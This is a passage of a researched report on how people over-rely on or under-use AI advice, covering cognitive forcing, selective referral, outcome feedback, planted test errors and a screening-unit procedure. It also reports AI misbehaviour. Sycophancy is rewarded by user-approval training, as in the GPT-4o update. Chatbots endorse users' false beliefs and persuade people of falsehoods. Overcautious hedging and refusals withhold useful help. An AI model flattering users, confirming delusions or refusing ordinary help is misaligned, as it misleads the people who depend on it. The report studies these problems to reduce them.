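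Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors recognise errors. Their figures show that radiologists followed wrong advice less often with this format than with a ranked list, but about as rarely with a single diagnosis. The reasoning seems to have helped mainly by making them more likely to accept right answers. GPT-4 was also right on one more case in this format than when it gave a single diagnosis. The format's advantage remained after a statistical adjustment for GPT-4's accuracy, but it was not significant on the cases where all three formats were right or all were wrong. GPT-4 working alone outperformed every group in the study.

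The ranked list is the clearer warning because Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options can seem complete and discourage people from thinking of a sixth. Such a list still looks like good practice, since doctors are taught to consider several diagnoses.

### Evidence and findings

Another approach is to show people the evidence. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to decide whether to use an AI system's verdict on a factual claim or do more research. Everyone could open the two documents behind each verdict. Some also saw an explanation of the verdict, some an explanation of the system's uncertainty, and some neither.

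The type of explanation made no significant difference. Participants used wrong verdicts 39% of the time with an explanation of the verdict, 32% with an explanation of the uncertainty and 36% with neither. They said they relied on the documents more than on anything else, and 64% opened both documents for every claim. In earlier studies that linked to outside sources, only 10% to 28% of people clicked the links. Putting the evidence on the same screen may therefore encourage checking, although people with explanations opened fewer documents. But every group had the documents, so the experiment cannot show how much over-reliance they prevented.

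A system can also report what it finds without recommending a decision. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 other people decided whether to send medical help or the police to someone in a mental health crisis. Without AI, their decisions showed no bias. Recommendations from a biased system made them choose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the same system only flagged information about the case, their decisions stayed unbiased.

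However, people may also ignore a useful flag. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) tested another indirect form of advice, telling participants which treatments to avoid. This advice changed their decisions little, whether it was good or bad.

### Cognitive forcing

Cognitive forcing, or making people think before they can accept a recommendation, comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026). Examples from these fields include checklists and pauses to consider another diagnosis.

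In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied the method to AI advice. They analysed the answers of 199 people recruited online, who looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its advice and an explanation immediately. Others used one of three forcing designs: they answered before seeing the advice and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for it, or clicked a button to see it.

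| | Advice shown at once | Forcing designs | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identified the right ingredient, all questions | 56% | 57% | 42% |
| Identified it when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 64% | 48% | – |

Forcing designs reduced over-reliance by 16 percentage points but did not improve overall accuracy. On questions the AI got wrong, people using these designs still did much worse than people without AI. The averages imply that, on questions the AI got right, people using forcing designs were correct about 67% of the time, compared with about 72% for people shown the advice at once. Vasconcelos and colleagues also note that forcing designs reduced reliance on correct advice.

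Forcing raised accuracy by 19 points on questions the AI got wrong and lowered it by about 5 on those it got right, so it would raise overall accuracy only if the AI were wrong more than about 21% of the time (5 ÷ 24). The estimate is rough, but few hospitals would buy a system that inaccurate. With a more accurate system, the case for forcing depends on whether accepting wrong advice does more harm than rejecting right advice.

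Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex. They also liked and trusted them slightly less, though these differences could be due to chance. People who liked or trusted their system more tended to do worse when it was wrong, so a satisfaction survey could lead an employer to choose the less safe design. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* quotes an expert who expects professionals in high-stakes work to tolerate more friction than consumers. But forcing may help some professionals more than others, as *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* cites evidence that it is more helpful to people who enjoy effortful thinking.

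#### Later tests

Later experiments have been less encouraging. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 people planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that tried to manipulate them. A warning at the moment of manipulation cut the rate at which they followed its suggestions from 71.7% to 53.7%. Making people write a response to the warning had no detectable further benefit, but each group had only 30 people, too few to rule out a small one.

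*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) tested whether seeing an AI's evidence first has a lasting effect on judgement. Its 552 participants practised checking health claims, some with an AI that gave its answer first and some with one that showed the evidence first. About eight days later, 474 of them judged new claims without an AI answer. Those who had seen the evidence first did no better, and the small difference slightly favoured those who had seen the answer first. The AI was always right during practice, so the experiment tested learning and not resistance to wrong advice.

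Delaying an AI's advice can also make people miss good recommendations. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), participants made medical decisions against a countdown, and the AI's recommendation appeared after a delay. They had already answered and moved on in 103 of 306 cases where the recommendation was right and in 31 of 102 where it was wrong, so they missed good and bad advice at similar rates. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions helped doctors who saw them before forming a view but did little for those who saw them afterwards.

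People can also follow a routine without thinking. A doctor who must answer before seeing the AI's advice can click "no recall" on every scan and then copy the AI. Doctors in the kidney trial may have put less effort into their first answers because they knew GPT-5's help was coming. Fischer and Schraffenberger, in *How to Measure Cognitive Engagement in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making?*, note that there is no simple way to measure whether someone is thinking.

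*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) criticises cognitive forcing because it still explains only the machine's preferred answer. It proposes building support around the person's own hypotheses. For example, a doctor who suspected a harmless cyst would see the evidence for and against both a cyst and cancer. This might keep the doctor from anchoring on one answer, but it would also give them more to read.

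### Displayed uncertainty

A system can show how confident it is, so that people know which answers to check. In the fact-checking experiment, participants used 62.6% of the verdicts that came with high certainty and 46.5% of those with low certainty. But Warren and colleagues had chosen claims so that high certainty did not indicate a correct verdict, which means participants responded to the number even though it could not help them decide which verdicts to trust.

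Displayed confidence is useful only if it is calibrated. Checking ten answers marked "60%" will then turn up about four errors, while checking ten marked "90%" will turn up about one. Even then, people may not use the number well. Buçinca and colleagues showed some participants the AI's confidence whenever it was uncertain, but these participants did not do significantly better than those who saw only the explanation.

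### Sending only some cases to a person

When a system is likely to be wrong, it can instead withhold its answer and refer the case to a doctor. The earlier calculation about 40 doubtful scans suggested that this could work better than either the system alone or a doctor who reviews every scan. But the calculation assumed that doctors would read referred scans as well as any others.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this kind of assumption with 259 hospital clinicians. Each treated simulated patients with acute respiratory failure, which can be caused by pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or a combination of them. The AI gave a separate score for each cause. For one group, it hid scores that were likely to mislead and displayed "the model defers to you". The table covers the decisions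 on which the AI's score was wrong or, in a few cases, withheld although it was right:

| | No AI | Misleading score shown | Score withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the score prevented the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed ones. Clinicians may have taken a withheld score as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, or concentrated on the causes for which they could see a score. They missed these treatments even though everyone had to confirm beforehand that a withheld score did not mean the condition was absent. Clinicians who had used AI at work before did about as well with withheld scores as with no AI, but they also differed from the others in age and profession.

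The researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which scores to hide. A real system would have to guess, and would sometimes display a wrong score with confidence. Referring the whole case may be safer, because no partial answer would distract the clinician. Jabbour and colleagues cite a wildlife conservation study by Bondi and colleagues in which the AI showed either everything or nothing, and withholding its output did reduce the harm from wrong advice.

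### Feedback on outcomes

People can't learn when to trust a system if they never find out whether it was right. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2026), Berger, Burton and colleagues re-examined the 74 studies in Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 analysis and found that participants received the correct answer after each case in only 10 of them.

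With both explanations and feedback, people and AI together tended to outperform whichever was better alone, by 0.30 standard deviations. With explanations but no feedback, they did worse than the better one alone, by 0.31. This fits the idea that people need to see results to learn which explanations to believe. But the 0.30 figure rests on only 24 effect sizes, and its margin of error includes zero. None of the studies randomly assigned feedback, so other differences between them may explain the gap.

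A newer experiment shows how feedback can fail. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), 105 doctors decided whether to give a drug to each of 60 fictitious patients. An AI had labelled half the patients highly sensitive to the drug and half less sensitive. The labels were meaningless, because in both groups 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated ones recovered. The doctors saw the outcome after every decision.

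The doctors gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. Afterwards, they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, when the correct answer for both was 50. Their own choices made the labels look right, because at those treatment rates about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with only about 14 of the other 30. To find the mistake, a doctor had to compare treated with untreated patients in each group, but only about three patients in the first group went untreated.

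Feedback has to include cases where people did not follow the AI, and someone may need to show them how those cases compare with the ones where they did. In breast screening, a biopsy soon shows whether a recalled woman has cancer, but a missed cancer may not appear for years. Benefits offices have a similar gap in feedback, because a wrong refusal may never come to light if the family doesn't appeal.

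### Planted errors

Planted errors can provide feedback sooner. Airport security officers examine X-ray images of thousands of bags, almost none of which contain a weapon. Many airports use software that inserts an image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of an ordinary bag. The officer finds out straight away that the image was a test, whether or not they spotted it. The airport can also measure how often officers spot weapons, which it could never do from the few real ones.

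A hospital could do the same with wrong AI outputs. In the earlier screening example, a doctor came across a cancer missed by the AI about once every 20 working days. If the hospital added one old scan a day showing a known cancer the AI had missed, the doctor would see about 21 missed cancers in that time instead of one. This might keep the doctor alert, but the hospital would then be measuring how well the doctor spots daily errors, which are easier to spot than monthly ones.

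Suppose a doctor catches 14 of 20 planted errors, or 70%. With so few tests, the doctor's true rate could plausibly be from 46% to 88%. If ten doctors together catch 140 of 200, the range for the department narrows to about 64% to 76%. In a month, the hospital can therefore estimate the department's rate much more precisely than any one doctor's.

Doctors can get low scores by chance, which is a practical reason to limit surveillance. If all ten doctors had a true rate of 70%, each would still have about a 5% chance of catching ten or fewer of the tests in a given month. A manager who investigated everyone with such a score would investigate at least one doctor in about 39% of months, purely by chance. Mitchell and colleagues suggest responding to a missed test with a break, a change of task or retraining, which does less damage than an investigation if the result was bad luck.

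Staff can also game the test. A doctor who recalled every woman would catch every planted cancer, so the hospital should also plant healthy scans with correct AI outputs and count the unnecessary recalls. Doctors might also learn to recognise planted scans by the scans' age or image quality, just as benefits staff might spot invented claimants if their files were unusually tidy.

### Workload, practice and overrides

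Limits on workload can give staff more time for each decision, which changes to screens cannot. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), participants estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. On average, they moved about halfway towards the AI. For example, someone who first said 20% and then saw an AI estimate of 40% would typically settle on about 30%. They appeared to give the AI more weight under time pressure, which supports limiting workload. However, giving the AI more weight is a mistake only when it is less accurate than the person. The experiment also did not test a workload limit over months of real work. Cutting a doctor's load from 100 scans a day to 80 would require 25% more doctors' time to read the same number of scans.

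Rotation and breaks are meant to restore attention, and unaided practice is meant to preserve skill. These are sensible precautions, but the evidence that they help people who work with AI is indirect. Faas and colleagues draw on research into job design, which suggests that people stay motivated when work is stimulating, uses their skills, gives them some control, connects them with colleagues and makes tolerable demands. A job spent checking AI outputs alone all day could lack most of these qualities.

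If AI raises a detection rate by about 4 percentage points, as it did in the veterans' study, having staff practise without it on 10% of real cases lowers the overall rate by about 0.4 points. Practising on old cases avoids this loss and takes only staff time. It also shows how accurate each person is without AI, which the hospital needs to know to tell whether the AI is helping.

Staff who override the system need protection from blame. But rewarding overrides would encourage bad ones too, and doctors already reject a lot of good advice, as the kidney trial showed. It would be fairer to hold staff equally responsible for accepting and overriding the system's advice, and to judge both decisions on the information they had at the time. Managers could review equal samples of each, without setting a target for either.

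### A procedure for a breast-screening unit

A screening unit could combine these measures as follows:

| What the unit does | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Each doctor records "recall" or "no recall" before seeing the AI's output | Partly supported: forcing reduced over-reliance in the meal experiment, but not overall errors, and later results are weaker |
| The AI marks suspicious areas beside earlier scans and does not rank diagnoses | Partly supported by experiments on other tasks |
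| When the AI is unsure, two doctors read the whole scan without its output | Untested; Jabbour and colleagues' results are a warning against withholding only part of an answer |
| Doctors regularly see biopsy results and later cancers, both for cases where they agreed with the AI and for those where they did not | Promising correlations, but the doctors in Vinas and colleagues' experiment failed to learn from outcomes |
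| The unit plants old scans with right and wrong AI outputs, and managers see only pooled results | Untested as a way to reduce over-reliance on AI |
| The unit limits daily readings and schedules breaks | Time pressure appeared to increase the weight people gave to AI; the limits themselves are untested |
| Doctors read a set of old scans without AI every month | Untested |
| Managers review equal samples of accepted and overridden outputs | Untested |

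The unit should test the first step before making it permanent, because recording an answer takes time. If it adds 10 seconds per scan, a doctor who reads 100 scans a day loses about 17 minutes. The unit could require a first answer in a random half of its sessions and compare how doctors handled the planted scans. Doctors who answer first might catch more of the AI's misses but also recall more healthy women. The unit would then have to decide how many unnecessary recalls to accept for each extra cancer found.

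## How an AI system's own manner of answering affects reliance

The screening unit's procedure changes when and how staff see an AI's output. With a chatbot, developers can also change how the system answers. A credit score is a single number that answers one question, and a bank can count how often it was misleading. A chatbot built on a large language model will answer almost any question in fluent prose, and Mitchell and colleagues point out that there is often no single correct answer to check it against. They cite research in which users took a fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy.

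A chatbot can also respond to the user's own opinion. Suppose a doctor types that a lump is probably a harmless cyst and asks for a second opinion. The chatbot can agree, argue for another diagnosis or ask what the doctor saw on the scan. If it would have agreed with any diagnosis, its agreement adds no evidence, although the doctor may feel more certain. Arguments can also mislead. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,724 Americans, which found that chatbots can persuade people of falsehoods.

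### Fewer people say "I don't know"

Someone who is unsure can delay a decision. A radiologist can order another scan, and a caseworker can ask for a missing payslip. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether AI advice makes people less willing to withhold an answer. Across five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer.

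The researchers chose details that rarely appear in online text, so their chatbot, Step 3.5 Flash, was nearly always wrong. They wanted to rule out good advice as the reason for any change, because following good advice is sensible.

In the first experiment, participants could consult the live chatbot, which failed to respond to about 10% of requests. The second used recorded wrong answers instead. In the other three, half the participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining.

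| Experiment | People | Declined to answer: no AI / AI | Correct: no AI / AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Live chatbot | 314 | 36% / 6% | – |
| 2. Recorded answers | 310 | 44% / 3% | – |
| 3. Confidence ratings added, unpaid | 812 in total | 17% / 1% | 28% / 10% |
| 3. The same, paid for accuracy | | 21% / 2% | 33% / 17% |
| 4. Reminders of any payment, unpaid | 843 in total | 32% / 2% | 28% / 11% |
| 4. The same, paid for accuracy | | 41% / 8% | 27% / 16% |
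| 5. Advice shown automatically, unpaid | 853 in total | 35% / 1% | 27% / 7% |
| 5. The same, paid for accuracy | | 39% / 7% | 27% / 14% |

Among unpaid participants in the fourth experiment, the AI raised wrong answers from 40% of all answers to 87%. About 30 percentage points of that rise came from people who would otherwise have declined to answer, and the other 17 from people who would otherwise have been right.

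Participants with AI were also more confident. In the third experiment, the only one that measured confidence, unpaid participants without AI rated theirs at an average of 29.6 out of 100, and those with AI at 75.9. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* quotes Capraro as saying that "the accuracy was only one third, but they were twice as confident." The fall from 44% to 3% in the same article comes from a different experiment. In the third experiment, fewer people declined to answer even without AI, perhaps because being asked to rate their confidence encouraged them to guess.

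#### What payment changed

In the fourth experiment, paying people for accuracy made them more careful. They consulted the AI on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, got more answers right and declined more often. They still did much worse than people without AI. At the average rates in the table, a paid participant would have lost about 36 cents with AI and 3 cents without it, and would have lost nothing by declining every question.

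Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that AI would weaken the effect of payment on people's willingness to decline, but they found no sign of this. Payment raised that willingness by similar amounts with and without AI. They conclude that AI reduced people's willingness to decline, not their ability to. That is encouraging for employers, who can influence willingness. But we can infer little from a 10-cent penalty about how a doctor who fears harming a patient, or a caseworker whose manager counts closed files, would behave.

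#### Why the results may not apply to everyday use

People who ask a chatbot about a film usually have good reason to expect a right answer. Marcoccia and colleagues also tried newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which were often right on all but the hardest questions. If the AI had been right nine times out of ten, people who stopped saying "I don't know" would have gained many more right answers than wrong ones. The experiments show that having an AI's answer available changes whether people answer at all, but the harm depends on how often the AI is wrong. Nobody has tested whether people's willingness to say "I don't know" falls as far when the advice is usually right.

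Most participants also had only a vague memory to check the advice against, whereas a radiologist can check it against the scan. People can also give advice too little weight. The University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* describes two experiments in which 89 people underused the advice of seven artificial advisers of varying quality.

### How training can reward agreement

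Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which sycophantic models endorsed users' behaviour more often than people judging the same situations did. Users still preferred these models and trusted them more.

That preference matters because developers use people's ratings in training. Typically, people compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains a second model, called a preference model, to predict which answer they will like. The developer then adjusts the chatbot to produce answers that the preference model scores highly, so if people tend to like agreement, the chatbot learns to agree.

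Developers usually combine several signals, so the result depends on how much weight they give to approval. Suppose a user makes a mistake, and the chatbot can either correct it or agree:

| | Accuracy score | Approval score | Total with 20% weight on approval | Total with 50% weight on approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects the user | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Agrees with the user | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.70 |

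With these scores, training favours agreement once approval has more than about 44% of the weight.

In April 2025, an OpenAI update made its GPT-4o model noticeably more sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes the company as explaining that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check." Overseers' approvals of AI agents could have the same effect if developers train on them.

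### Conversations in which users gave up judgement

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for the effects of such behaviour in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude models from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. They used Claude itself to rate each conversation, from none to severe, for three risks:

- **Distorted beliefs.** The AI might confirm a user's delusion that the government is following them.
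- **Distorted value judgements.** A user might ask whether a partner is "toxic" and accept the verdict.
- **Distorted actions.** A user might send an AI-written message to a partner word for word.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. But at that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such cases among them. In these cases, the AI seldom invented facts and more often endorsed what the user already believed.

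Moderate or severe risks appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and 5% of those about health, but in fewer than 1% of those about software development.

These are mostly rates of *potential* harm. Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had adopted or acted on false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and signs of actions that users regretted or that did not reflect their values in 0.018%. Some users wrote that a message they sent "wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, because someone who regrets a decision may never return to tell the chatbot. The ratings are also approximate. Claude's rating was within one level of a human's in more than 95% of test cases, a loose standard on a four-level scale.

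The study does not measure over-reliance directly, because a user who hands over a decision may still get good advice. It also covers people making choices about their own lives, not professionals deciding about others, so its results matter more for patients who ask a chatbot whether to accept a treatment than for radiologists checking an AI system's output.

#### Users liked these conversations

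Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Those with a moderate or severe risk received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings were also above average when users had adopted false beliefs, perhaps because they had not noticed the problem. Ratings were well below average when users had acted against their values, since many of them had expressed regret.

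People choose which conversations to rate, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more cautious answer to the same question. To test the training signal more directly, the researchers wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited users' dependence and generated 32 answers to each. They then selected the answers that scored highest on one of Anthropic's preference models, which the company had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. The selection did not change the share of answers that encouraged dependence by much, so this preference model would have neither fixed the problem nor made it much worse.

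### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Both companies publish documents that describe how their models should behave. Anthropic released its current constitution in January 2026 and uses it in training. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith accept reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, but the model should respond differently to someone who wants to improve. They also write that trust in an AI should depend on how reliable it is, as trust in a doctor or an encyclopedia does. This comes close to the idea of appropriate reliance.

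Under the constitution, Claude should admit when it does not know something and express neither more nor less confidence than it has. It should also encourage independent thinking and be wary of promoting its own views, partly because a single model talks to so many people that nudging them even slightly towards its views could make a society's opinions more alike.

OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the latest version on 29 October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), under this version models should be truthful about their uncertainty and strengthen people's ability "to understand, choose and act for themselves." OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record an earlier update, in August, that clarified how models should handle false premises and added a section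 called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) referred to maximising users' autonomy and their ability to customise the tool. The new wording addresses over-reliance more directly, because a user with full autonomy can still delegate a decision without understanding it. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the two versions similar in practice. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and give little guidance on hard cases. The hard cases are the important ones for reliance, such as when a confident user is probably wrong but has information the model lacks.

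#### Rules for customers

Behaviour documents guide the model, while usage policies bind the people and companies that use it. Anthropic's latest usage policy, which took effect on 12 November 2026, tightened the rules on surveillance, election targeting and AI-controlled hardware, according to *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won't Say What It Protects* (Goa, 2026).

A usage policy can also require a person to review high-stakes outputs, but this has the weakness Green found in government policies. A bank could comply by having an employee approve each loan refusal in 20 seconds, and the AI company would rarely know. Developers can instead restrict the model itself. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists a rule from an earlier version under which models were to provide information "without giving regulated advice". Such a rule does not depend on a reviewer's attention,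 but it may withhold help from someone who cannot afford a lawyer or doctor.

### Whether models behave as their developers intend

Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) acknowledges that Claude's outputs may not always match its ideals. *SpecEval* (2025) tests models against their developers' own documents and reports significant gaps. One of its examples is the sycophantic GPT-4o update, which contradicted OpenAI's specification. A version of the specification from two months earlier had already explicitly told models not to be sycophantic.

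The film questions are a small test of the aim to admit uncertainty. All three newer models the researchers checked failed the hardest one, about the vehicle a character drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*. The researchers chose the questions to provoke made-up answers, so this result shows that the problem persists but not how common it is.

Sharma and colleagues collected the conversations a month before Anthropic published the new constitution, so their results cannot show whether it works. Repeating the analysis on newer models would help, but the people who use Claude and what they ask about also change. Giving old and new models the same prompts would be a fairer comparison.

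### When caution withholds useful help

A model that hedges every answer can also do harm. Askell and Carlsmith write that unhelpfulness is never "trivially safe", and they list excessive warnings and overcautious answers to medical, legal and financial questions among the failures to avoid. In the kidney trial, under-reliance on GPT-5 led to far more wrong answers than over-reliance did, which supports their concern. More hedging might have led the doctors to reject even more good advice. Putting a warning on every answer also doesn't help users decide which answers to check.

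Whether a refusal helps depends on what the user does next. Suppose a chatbot gets 900 of 1,000 questions right when it answers them all, and users accept every answer. A more cautious version declines 150 questions, including 60 that it would have got wrong:

| | Right | Wrong | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 900 | 100 | 0 |
| Declines 150; users guess and are right half the time | 885 | 115 | 0 |
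| Declines 150; users refer them to an expert | 810 | 40 | 150 |

If users guess, the cautious version is worse in every respect. If they refer the questions to an expert, the cautious version prevents 60 wrong answers but delays all 150 decisions. It is then better only if a wrong answer does more than 2.5 times (150 ÷ 60) as much harm as a delay. Counting the expert's time would raise that figure.

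To find the right balance, researchers could randomly assign professionals to versions of the same model that differ only in how they answer. One would answer directly, another would state its confidence and decline when it was too low, and a third would ask for the user's view before answering. The cases would need known answers and a realistic share of AI errors, and participants would have to be able to refer a case or ask for more evidence. Researchers would then count right decisions, wrong decisions and referrals, weighting each by its consequences.

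The developer should also ask participants which version they preferred, but should not choose between the versions on that basis. If the most popular version led to the most harmful decisions, the developer would know not to train on approval alone.
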